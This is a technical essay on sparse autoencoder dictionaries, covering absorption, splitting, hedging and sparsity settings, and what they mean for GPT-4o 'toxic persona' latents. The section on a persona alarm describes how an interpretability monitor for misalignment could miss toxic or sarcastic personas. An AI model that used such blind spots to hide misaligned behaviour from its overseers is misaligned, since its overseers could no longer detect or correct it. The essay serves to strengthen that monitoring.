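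We first train an SAE with a single latent, again omitting the offsets. The best direction is about 0.86s + 0.36a + 0.36f, with an average squared error of 0.023. This latent fires on every sarcastic token, so a researcher would call it a sarcasm latent, although its direction leans towards the two common varieties. Merging correlated features in a dictionary that is too small is called hedging.

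With two latents and k = 1, the best directions are close to (s + a)/√2 and (s + f)/√2. The error falls to about 0.004, and the sarcasm latent splits in two.

With three latents, the SAE has room for the true directions s, a and f. But it could also keep the two split latents and use the third for s. The two dictionaries compare as follows:

| | True directions | Split latents plus s |
|---|---|---|
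| Latents needed on sarcastic advice or fiction | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of their activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average sum over all tokens | 0.09 | 0.067 |
| Average error if k = 1 | 0.04 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly if two latents may fire, but the second has a lower L1 penalty, so training with that penalty favours it. TopK with k = 1 also favours the second. With a larger k, the second dictionary lets another latent fire on these tokens, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

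The third latent of the favoured dictionary points exactly along s and activates only on sarcastic tokens. But it is inactive on 80% of sarcastic tokens because the narrower latents represent sarcasm there instead, which is called feature absorption. In the earlier example from Peng and colleagues, the L1 penalty was lower for the true directions than for an alternative that subtracted part of the parent from the child. Absorption adds the parent to the child instead, and this lowers the penalty.

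Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the general argument. They let a number δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). If the parent and child occur together with probability p₁₁, and the parent occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the expected sum of activations is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Reconstruction is exact for every δ, so more absorption always lowers the loss. Their formula lets the child's decoder direction be longer than one. If we fix its length at one, the sum on the shared tokens becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

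The proof compares only dictionaries within this one family, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, it does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. But Chanin and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in SAEs they trained on artificial data. An SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When they let one feature (the child) occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing wherever the child was present. A variant of TopK, with no L1 penalty, produced the same result.

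A strong penalty can have the opposite effect and remove the children. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a family with q children active at once, where each child differs from the shared family direction by a part of size α. If every active latent costs λ, separate latents for the children cost qλ. One shared latent costs only λ but leaves an error of qα². The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

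λ > α²q/(q − 1)

Zhang also calls this absorption, although here the parent latent replaces the child latents. So the same family of concepts can have one latent or several, depending on the settings.

### Absorption in first-letter latents

Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs on the first letters of words, because a word's first letter is easy to verify, unlike a trait such as sarcasm. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter and examined the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations, and looked for the latent that best matched the probe.

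In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to be a clear latent for words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", while latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

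The researchers then set latent 1085 to zero on "short". The model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average of the others, fell by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Removing only the part of latent 1085's direction outside its S component had no significant effect. The model had evidently been using the "short" latent to identify the word's first letter as S.

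To measure how often this happens, the team first separated absorption from harmless splitting. One SAE, for example, had a latent for lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L", which together covered the letter well. The team added latents to a classifier one at a time and counted a latent as a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the letter's main latents activated. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction partly matched the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

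The average absorption rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, reaching about 0.35. Absorption also occurred in every other SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including TopK SAEs for a small Llama model. They consider their rates conservative because the method misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed role or the main latent fires weakly. However, Shi and colleagues note that Chanin's team set the thresholds by hand and gave no estimate of false positives. The method also stops working from layer 18 onward in Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

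Later studies also link larger dictionaries to more absorption. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs with a broader measure that includes partial absorption and absorption by several latents. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 improved reconstruction for all seven SAE designs but worsened absorption for all except the one that uses nested dictionaries. A team that chose its dictionary size by reconstruction error alone would therefore tend to get more absorption.

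*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the idea that an absorbing "child" latent fires only where its parent, the latent it replaces, also fires. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs did so, and each accounted for only about 1% of the tokens its parent missed. The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two of the model's concepts, and that a "miss" exists only relative to a label chosen by people. The lack of nesting is weaker evidence than it looks, because absorption itself stops the parent from firing on the child's tokens. The 1% figure matters more in practice, because if hundreds of latents each absorb a little, finding one of them recovers very few of the missed tokens.

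### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary could contain finer versions of the same features, or features that the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to distinguish these cases. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on layer 8 of GPT-2 and inserted latents from one SAE into another.

Leask and colleagues inserted individual latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents into one with 768. A latent usually reduced the reconstruction error if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. They call such latents novel because they add information that the smaller SAE lacks. Latents above the threshold usually increased the error because the combined dictionary represented the same information twice. The 657 novel latents made up 43% of the larger dictionary, and adding all of them reduced the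 error by almost 10%. When the researchers compared SAEs of equal size, only 6% of latents fell below the threshold, so a difference in seed explains little of the 43%.

One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE, so the smaller dictionary had left out part of this feature.

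The remaining latents rework what the smaller SAE already represents. Leask and colleagues grouped them with their counterparts in the smaller SAE and swapped whole groups, which almost always reduced the number of active latents. By alternating the two steps, they could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. However, the best threshold for separating the two kinds of latent is not fixed, and for two SAEs of Gemma 2 2B it was 0.4 instead of 0.7.

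Some of the reworked latents were close to several latents in the smaller SAE. Splitting alone would give each one a single predecessor, so this suggests that larger dictionaries also combine features, which is called composition. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger one can give each of the nine combinations its own latent and activate only one, which is sparser but leaves no separate latent for blue or for square.

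The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

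But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE decomposes decoder weights and was not tested on activations or interventions. A sum of broader directions can approximate the Einstein direction, but GPT-2 may not build it that way. A "scientist" latent in a small SAE could equally be an average over Einstein, Curie and many others, and we can't tell from the directions alone which description is more basic.

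### Why the best dictionary has no hierarchies

Absorption might seem to be a fault of training that a better optimiser would correct. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that it follows from the objective. The theory covers squared error plus an L1 penalty, with decoder directions of length one and an ideal encoder. At a minimum of this loss, no small change to the latents can reduce it. Dorrell derives a condition that every such minimum must satisfy. For two latents that are each sometimes off, it becomes

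min(z₂)/mean(z₂) ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ max(z₂)/mean(z₂)

Here θ is the angle between the two decoder directions. The mean covers all tokens, while the minimum and maximum cover only tokens where latent 1 is off. The same must hold with the latents swapped, and the full condition involves all latents at once.

Let latent 1 stand for dogs and latent 2 for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the minimum and maximum are both zero. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two directions must be identical. A dictionary with separate dog and labrador latents that fire together on labradors therefore cannot be optimal, whatever the angle between them. The true directions in the sarcasm example are not optimal either, so training that started from them could still lower the loss by moving away.

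Splitting and absorption both solve the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. Suppose the dog latent doesn't fire on labradors, and the labrador latent fires with constant strength on 1% of tokens. The labrador latent's maximum while the dog latent is off is then 100 times its mean, so any angle is allowed. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting where one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". If the dictionary has no labrador latent, the dog direction must lean towards labradors, as the single sarcasm latent leaned towards advice and fiction.

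Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The same SAE did produce violations on French or German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these tended to be hierarchies. For example, a latent for French loan words fired widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent fired. Latents that exclude one another on the training data may therefore overlap on other data. OpenAI trained its SAE on the base model and applied it to conversations with fine-tuned chat models, so its persona latents could relate to one another differently there. Counting violations would be an easy way to measure how badly the dictionary fits the new data.

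The splitting can continue past natural categories. Suppose two latents with different directions d₁ and d₂ fire on one token, with strengths z₁ and z₂. A single latent pointing along their weighted sum could rebuild the same vector with strength ‖z₁d₁ + z₂d₂‖, which is less than z₁ + z₂. If latents are plentiful, the L1 penalty therefore favours a separate latent for every activation. Activations can share a latent without increasing the loss only if they lie on the same ray from the offset b. Dorrell shows that an additional latent can reduce the loss whenever any activation's reconstruction error is longer than λ. Real activations rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so a wider dictionary will keep dividing them more finely until no error is longer than λ.

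An experiment by Makelov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, shows that such divisions need not reflect features in the data. The data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. A researcher who chose the dictionary with the lowest loss would therefore have greatly overestimated the number of features.

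Dorrell's results apply to the L1 loss, and the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. TopK SAEs such as OpenAI's need a separate argument, but they have a similar problem at extreme dictionary sizes. Karvonen and colleagues observe that an infinitely large SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

### Whether any size is correct

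Reconstruction error and sparsity don't determine a correct number of latents. In the GPT-2 series, the error fell with every doubling of the dictionary size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, while the number of active latents stayed near 40. Performance on practical tasks doesn't determine one either. When Leask and colleagues tested how well single latents identified concepts such as the sentiment of a review, the best size depended on the dataset. They conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and advise researchers to try several sizes for their task.

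A broad feature found by a small SAE can be real even if a larger SAE splits it into narrower ones. A language model may well represent both that an animal is a labrador and that it is a dog. Dorrell considers it natural for "base64" and "ASCII in base64" to coexist, and warns against reading splitting as evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

I think that comparison holds for clean splits, such as upper-case and lower-case L, but fails for the thousand latents that divide two clouds and for an absorbed latent, which fires on sarcasm except where another latent fires instead. Even where the comparison holds, accepting it means giving up the claim that the features are unique. If a dictionary of 2.1 million latents contains a toxic persona feature for GPT-4o, we can't tell from that whether a dictionary of another size would contain one broader feature or ten narrower ones.

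### One sarcastic persona or several

The ten latents that Wang and colleagues singled out in GPT-4o include a possible case of splitting. The four with the most similar decoder directions (#89, #31, #55 and #340) all relate to sarcasm, and their directions are much closer to one another than those of random latents. The first three differ mainly in setting (advice, reported speech and fiction), but in chat logs all three fire most strongly when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic.

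A single sarcastic persona, split by setting, would produce this pattern. The two split latents in the worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share the direction s. But several distinct characters with a similar tone could also have similar directions.

The behavioural evidence fits both readings. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice activated #249, the understatement latent. Steering with #55 produced absurd answers most readily. Separate personas would produce such differences, but so would split latents, because each carries its own setting along with the shared sarcasm. In Zhang's steering experiments, family directions and the directions of individual children had comparable effects on the model's output, so successful steering does not show which level the model uses.

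Training a smaller and a larger SAE on the same GPT-4o activations would give the two readings a chance to differ:

| Test | One persona, split by setting | Several personas |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dictionary | one latent close to all three, firing on all their passages | latents for the commonest personas, with high error on passages of the missing ones |
| Adding #55 to the smaller dictionary | error rises, because the information is already there | error falls if its persona was missing |
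| Larger dictionary | narrower settings replace the three, such as mock medical advice | the three return almost unchanged beside new latents |
| Steering along the difference between #31 and #55 | the setting changes but the sarcasm does not | one character gives way to another |

Hedging and splitting complicate the first three tests. A small dictionary may merge separate personas that often occur together, and a large one may divide even a genuine persona. Steering along the difference between the two split latents avoids this problem. In the worked example, subtracting one from the other leaves (a − f)/√2, which contains no sarcasm. The test works only if both latents contain about the same amount of the shared direction, so the researchers would have to adjust the proportions.

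Overlap in firing is weaker evidence that one latent is a child of another. If a latent in the larger dictionary fired only where the smaller dictionary's sarcasm latent did, it would look like a child of that latent. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a latent that met this criterion although its concept was unrelated to the supposed parent's. It fired only where the parent was weakly and spuriously active. Researchers would also need to check that the parent's direction helps to reconstruct the activations on the child's tokens.

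### Cases that a persona alarm could miss

Splitting mostly affects how a persona latent should be labeled, while absorption affects whether it fires. Wang and colleagues propose using latents such as #10 in an early-warning system for misalignment. If the dictionary also contained a narrower latent for toxic characters who give medical advice, and that latent had absorbed the general toxic direction, latent #10 would not fire when such characters appeared. Its strongest examples would look as convincing as before, because absorption removes correct activations without adding false ones.

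To see how this would affect model diffing, suppose fine-tuning in the worked example doubles the share of sarcastic advice from 2% to 4% of tokens. The average strength of sarcasm in the activations rises by 40%, from 0.05 to 0.07. But the average activation of the latent that points along s stays at 0.01, because that latent never fires on advice. An alarm based on this latent would not go off, even though the latent's direction is exactly right.

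Absorption can also weaken a latent's activation without eliminating it, and an alarm with a fixed threshold could then miss the feature. In one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial datasets, where the parent feature varied in strength, a parent of strength 1 activated its latent at only 0.22 when the child was present, and a parent of strength 0.75 did not activate it at all. In another dataset, where the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

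Latent #10's perfect record on OpenAI's synthetic datasets eases this worry somewhat, since absorption did not hide the change there. But OpenAI's dictionary is 32 times as large as the largest in Chanin and colleagues' study, where absorption increased with size. GPT-4o presumably represents many more concepts than Gemma 2 2B, so that trend may not hold for it. Absorption could also explain why latent #10 was barely active in some misaligned models fine-tuned on human-written answers, though Wang and colleagues suspect a separate phenomenon.

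OpenAI could look for absorption with data it already has. Any persona jailbreaks in its labelled set that barely activate latent #10 correspond to the S-words that did not activate latent 6510. OpenAI could check which other latents activate on these prompts, whether their directions contain part of direction #10, and whether removing that part changes the model's answer.

An alarm could also measure how far each activation extends along direction #10, whether or not the latent fires. In the worked example, sarcastic advice has the activation s + a, which extends a full unit along s even though the latent for s doesn't fire. This measurement would pick up interference from every other feature that overlaps the direction, so it might raise more false alarms. It would still depend on the dictionary that supplied the direction, and in a smaller dictionary that direction might lean towards whichever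 kinds of toxic character were most common in the training text.

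## Changing the sparsity level

Researchers who train an SAE also decide how many latents may fire on one token. They usually expect a stricter limit to make the latents easier to interpret and the reconstruction less accurate, but the limit also changes which directions the SAE learns. No published study appears to have followed a persona feature across sparsity levels, so the evidence comes from studies of features in general and from synthetic data.

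### What each limit does to an activation

Suppose a token contains one feature at strength s, and the SAE has a latent with exactly the right direction. With an L1 penalty, the loss for an activation z is

(s − z)² + λz

This is smallest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 activates its latent at 0.8, and a feature of strength 0.15 doesn't activate it. This effect, called shrinkage, reduces every activation by the same amount, so weak ones lose the largest share. If fine-tuning tripled the strength of a persona from 0.05 to 0.15, model diffing with this SAE would show no change.

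Cui and colleagues say the TopK autoencoder, which dates from 2013, was invented to address shrinkage. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), a ReLU encoder corresponds mathematically to a penalty on the size of the activations, and TopK to a penalty on their number. JumpReLU, another common design, is similar to TopK. It gives each latent its own threshold and leaves any activation above it at full size.

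TopK has a different drawback because it activates the same number of latents for every token. With k = 64, it activates 64 latents even for a token that contains only ten features, and it leaves out some features of a token that contains 100. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so k becomes an average and the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

In a small test, the share of features that SAEs found depended more on the number of active latents than on the choice between L1 and TopK. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. With about four latents active, TopK found every feature in all three seeds, and L1 found 77%. With 13 active, TopK found only 11%, and L1 SAEs with similar sparsity found 15% to 23%. TopK's reconstruction error was still about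 a tenth of L1's at that sparsity, so one could not tell from the error that most of its directions were wrong.

### Two correlated features

Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and sarcasm (0, 1). In the training text, 5% of tokens are only toxic, 10% are only sarcastic and 10% are both, always at strength 1. The remaining tokens have zero activation. Two thirds of toxic tokens are therefore sarcastic, compared with 20% of all tokens. We train an SAE with two latents and no offsets.

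With k = 1, the true directions leave an average squared error of 0.10, because the SAE drops one feature on every token that has both. Turning the toxicity latent towards sarcasm lowers the average error, because the latent then fits the combined tokens better and these are twice as common as the purely toxic ones, which it fits less well. The best direction, (0.79, 0.62), reduces the error to 0.022.

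With k = 2, the limit excludes nothing, so the true directions are again only one of infinitely many pairs that rebuild every token exactly.

| Limit | Best directions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| one latent per token | (0.79, 0.62) and (0, 1) | 0.022 |
| 0.35 latents per token on average | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| two latents per token | infinitely many pairs | 0 |

The middle row is the average number of features per token, 0.05 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.10. If the SAE can spread this budget freely over a batch, only the true pair reconstructs every token. A TopK limit can't spread it this way, because one latent per token is too few for the combined tokens and two are too many for the rest.

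### When the limit is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this problem in larger examples. They first gave a BatchTopK SAE five perpendicular features, one of which was positively correlated with each of the others. On average, two features were active. They started the SAE at the true directions and set the limit at 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved it away from those directions, and the other four latents each took on part of the correlated feature. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative part of it, and without correlation, the features did not mix. With a limit below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

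They also prove that if any input has more than k active features, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. The proof covers SAEs without offsets and features with positive strengths. Under those assumptions it predicts only positive mixing, so it doesn't explain the negative mixing in their experiments, although they say it does. The trained SAEs have offsets, which may account for the difference.

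A second test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. The SAE learned all of them when it was limited to 11 active latents. With a limit of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Most SAE papers compare dictionaries by their error at equal sparsity, which here would favor the mixtures over the true features. With a limit of 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many were still correct.

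The starting limit also mattered. An SAE that started with a limit of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Nobody knows the right limit for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions become more similar. For example, if latents i and j contain shares γᵢ and γⱼ of a common feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ. In the synthetic tests, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents was lowest at the true limit.

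They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply when the limit fell below roughly 200 active latents. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used a few latents to detect known concepts also worked best near 200 active latents. Most public SAEs for which they found a figure have fewer than 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse.

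The estimate of 200 is rough. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of limits, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure mainly for ruling out limits that are clearly too low. They also suspect that no single limit is right for a whole dictionary. At a limit of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

### Whether the right limit is enough

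An SAE can miss the true features even when the limit is set correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on data built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave them the correct dictionary size and limit. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Ordinary TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

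This problem is much harder than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, which had 50 features in 100 dimensions. The quantity k log(m/k) from compressed sensing is about 102 here, for only 100 dimensions, whereas for the realistic SAE it was 488 for 4,096 dimensions. The failure may therefore be weak evidence about language models, but it does show that the right limit helps only if the features are distinct enough.

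SAEs trained with a penalty can also settle at the wrong sparsity on their own. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on synthetic data with 256 known features. The SAEs reached almost the lowest possible error, but in every condition they matched less than 4% of the features on average, and about ten times too many latents were active. The features did not merge, even when all of them belonged to nested pairs, where theory predicts merging. The SAEs seem to have spread each feature over many latents, which can happen when too many latents are allowed to fire.

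Setting the limit too high does less damage in some other tests. On synthetic data, Tang and colleagues found that a TopK SAE recovered about 93% of the true features with a limit of k = 64 and 87% with k = 128. If about ten features were active at a time, as in their main benchmark, both limits were several times too high.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Features also mix when the dictionary has too few latents, however many of them may fire. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, isolated this effect by training an SAE with one latent on two perpendicular features. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs. The result depended on how often the second one occurred with it:

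| Second feature active when the first is on / off | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | the first feature alone |
| 20% / 0% | the first plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| 20% / 10% | a mixture with a weak L1 penalty, the first alone with a strong one |
| 10% / 20% | the first minus part of the second |

The stronger penalty helped only in the third case. There, a latent that includes some of the second feature also fires when that feature occurs alone, and the penalty discourages this. In the second case, the second feature never occurs alone, so mixing it in causes no extra firing. In the fourth case, the latent includes the second feature with a negative sign, which doesn't make it fire more often either. With a second latent, the SAE separated the correlated features perfectly in both the third and fourth cases, even with a weak penalty.

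One experiment measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. For comparison, a copy without the new latents was trained on the same tokens. If an old latent's direction included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part when the feature gets its own latent. In one case, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this component responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets.

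Hedging was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. Very low limits on the number of active latents also increased hedging, though much less than small dictionaries did. Hedging was weaker in L1 SAEs than in BatchTopK SAEs. A larger dictionary would reduce hedging but increase absorption, so researchers can't avoid both problems by changing the size alone.

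### Agreement between seeds

A stricter sparsity limit generally makes the dictionary more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. As before, stable latents reappear in almost all the other runs and unstable ones in almost none.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
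| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

As k rose from 32 to 80, the share of unstable latents more than doubled. BatchTopK gave almost the same results as TopK at k = 64, so the instability doesn't come from applying the limit to each token separately. The L1 SAEs had hardly any unstable latents, but even with 91 active they explained less variance than TopK did with 32. JumpReLU fits this trade-off between stability and explained variance poorly, because it explained as much variance as TopK at k = 80 with a third as many unstable latents.

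Paulo and Belrose found the same two patterns with their stricter matching rule. On Pythia-160M, the share of features common to two seeds fell as k rose. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. They attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local minima of the loss. TopK may add to it, because a tiny change in the weights can switch a latent on or off.

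The largest effect was in Pythia-70M, where Lim and colleagues measured a stable share of 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the latents never fired, but this explains only part of the fall, because only 16% of the active ones were stable. Adjusting the threshold to each dictionary didn't remove the gap either. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 coordinates, so k = 256 is the highest value at which the spark condition can guarantee unique codes. SAEs for larger models rarely come so close to that limit.

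### Why a stable dictionary can be wrong

The two-feature example shows how a strict sparsity limit can make a dictionary both reproducible and wrong. With k = 1, the pair (0.79, 0.62) and (0, 1) is the only best solution, so every run that reaches it returns the same tilted toxicity latent. With k = 2, the true pair is one of several best solutions, so different runs can return different ones. k = 1 would therefore score better on a seed test, even though the true directions are not the best solution at that setting.

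L1 SAEs can also be stable without being accurate. They were the most stable on GPT-2, but in the synthetic benchmark of Tang and colleagues, a ReLU SAE matched none of the true directions, while TopK matched most of them. A penalty can push every run toward the same dictionary, whether or not that dictionary is correct.

Song and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. In their synthetic test, agreement between runs rose along with recovery of the true directions and ended at a similar level, so they recommend using agreement as a substitute for recovery when the true directions are unknown. But their SAEs had the correct dictionary size and k. TopK was also the more consistent design in that test, though it was the less consistent one on GPT-2. Agreement seems to be a good guide to recovery when the settings are right, but researchers can't check whether they are right in a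 language model.

### What a persona latent might pick up

Everything that follows about personas is inference. A persona feature is a likely candidate for mixing because a character lasts for a whole passage. The feature is present on many tokens that also contain features for the current word, the grammar and the topic, all competing for the same k places. It also occurs mostly with certain tones and genres, as a villain's voice is more common in fiction than in technical writing.

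If k is too low, the persona latent should partly represent other features that often occur with the persona, as the toxicity latent partly represented sarcasm. Latents for those features may also represent part of the persona. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso analyse a similar case, in which one frequent feature mixes into many otherwise unrelated latents. An auditor would then find that the persona latent does not activate on some tokens where the character is present, and that traces of the character are spread across the dictionary.

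OpenAI used k = 64 for GPT-4o, which could be too low given the estimate of about 200 for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI's dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the ones in that study. A larger dictionary can give common combinations of features their own latents, so that each token needs fewer.

Two of the GPT-4o results are consistent with a limit that is too low. Steering with latent #10 made the model answer like a comic villain. The theatrical tone may be part of the toxic persona, or the latent may combine the persona with a feature for fiction or satire that often occurs with it. If the same feature were mixed into all three sarcasm latents, that would also explain why their directions are similar. For example, if each direction had length 1 and a sarcasm component of 0.6, the cosine similarity between any two would be 0.36 even if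 the rest of each direction were unrelated.

### A sweep over k

Researchers could test this by training SAEs with k = 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 on the same activations, with the same dictionary size and five seeds at each level. For the GPT-4o dictionary, these 30 runs would process about 4 trillion tokens, so it would be more practical to start with an open model that shows emergent misalignment. Each run should begin from fresh random weights, because an SAE that continued from a dictionary with a lower k might keep that dictionary's mistakes.

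In each SAE, the researchers would find the persona latent by repeating the whole model diffing and steering procedure, instead of looking only for the direction nearest to the old one. They would then compare the average cosine similarity between persona latents from different seeds at the same k with the average between those from different values of k. If the second average is clearly lower, the direction rotates with the sparsity level. They would have to report the similarities themselves, not only whether the latents match, because the usual threshold would count the tilted and true toxicity directions in the two-feature example, which have a cosine similarity of 0.79, as a match.

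They would also need to know what the latent rotates towards. They could rewrite neutral passages in a sarcastic tone, or as fiction, and subtract the average activations of the originals from those of the rewrites. This gives a direction for each tone and genre without using an SAE. If low k causes mixing, the persona latent's overlap with these directions should fall as k rises and then level off.

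| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| same direction at every k and in every seed | the sparsity level did not create the direction |
| overlap with tone and genre falls, then levels off | mixing at low k; the later direction is the better estimate |
| seeds agree at each k, but the direction keeps rotating | the setting determines the direction |
| seeds agree at low k and scatter at high k | a strict limit was choosing among several possible directions |

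The first result would still not show whether tone and persona are separate features, since no value of k can separate two features that always occur together. Before training anything, the researchers could check how often passages with a toxic speaker are plain in tone.

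## What readable explanations and steering effects prove

Researchers called latent #10 a toxic persona because of the texts that activate it and because steering along its direction made GPT-4o malicious. Each result supports the label only if a latent that did not represent a persona would probably have failed the same test. Several teams have therefore repeated the usual tests on models with random weights and on SAEs with random parts, where there should be little to find. Those controls concern features in general, but for steering there is also direct evidence on persona latents in open-weight models.

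### Readable latents in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For some copies, they redrew every weight matrix at random, keeping the trained matrix's mean and variance. For others, they kept the trained token embeddings (the input vectors that represent each token) and randomised the rest, or used the model from before training. None of these copies can predict text. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of its token embeddings, so the same token got a different vector each time.

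Researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B read the passages that activated a latent most strongly and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the randomised copies overlapped, and only the noise control scored near chance.

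An SAE can find readable latents in a random network because text is itself sparse. A word such as "trainers" is absent from most passages, and it enters the network as the same vector each time. If the inputs are sparse sums x = Dz, a random weight matrix W turns them into

Wx = (WD)z

When a linear layer transforms an input with a sparse code z, the output has the same code with different directions, so an SAE can still recover it. Real layers are not linear, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random two-layer networks seemed to preserve this sparsity or even increase it. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent in layer 12 fired on "trainers".

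One of their examples shows how an explanation can mislead. In layer 20 of a fully randomised copy, Llama described a latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The latent's strongest examples were Starkville, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark, so it was evidently responding to the word piece "Stark". Someone who read only the explanation might have taken the latent for something close to a persona.

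A simple measurement did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is higher when the activation is spread more widely. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, because most of their latents responded to one token or a few. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

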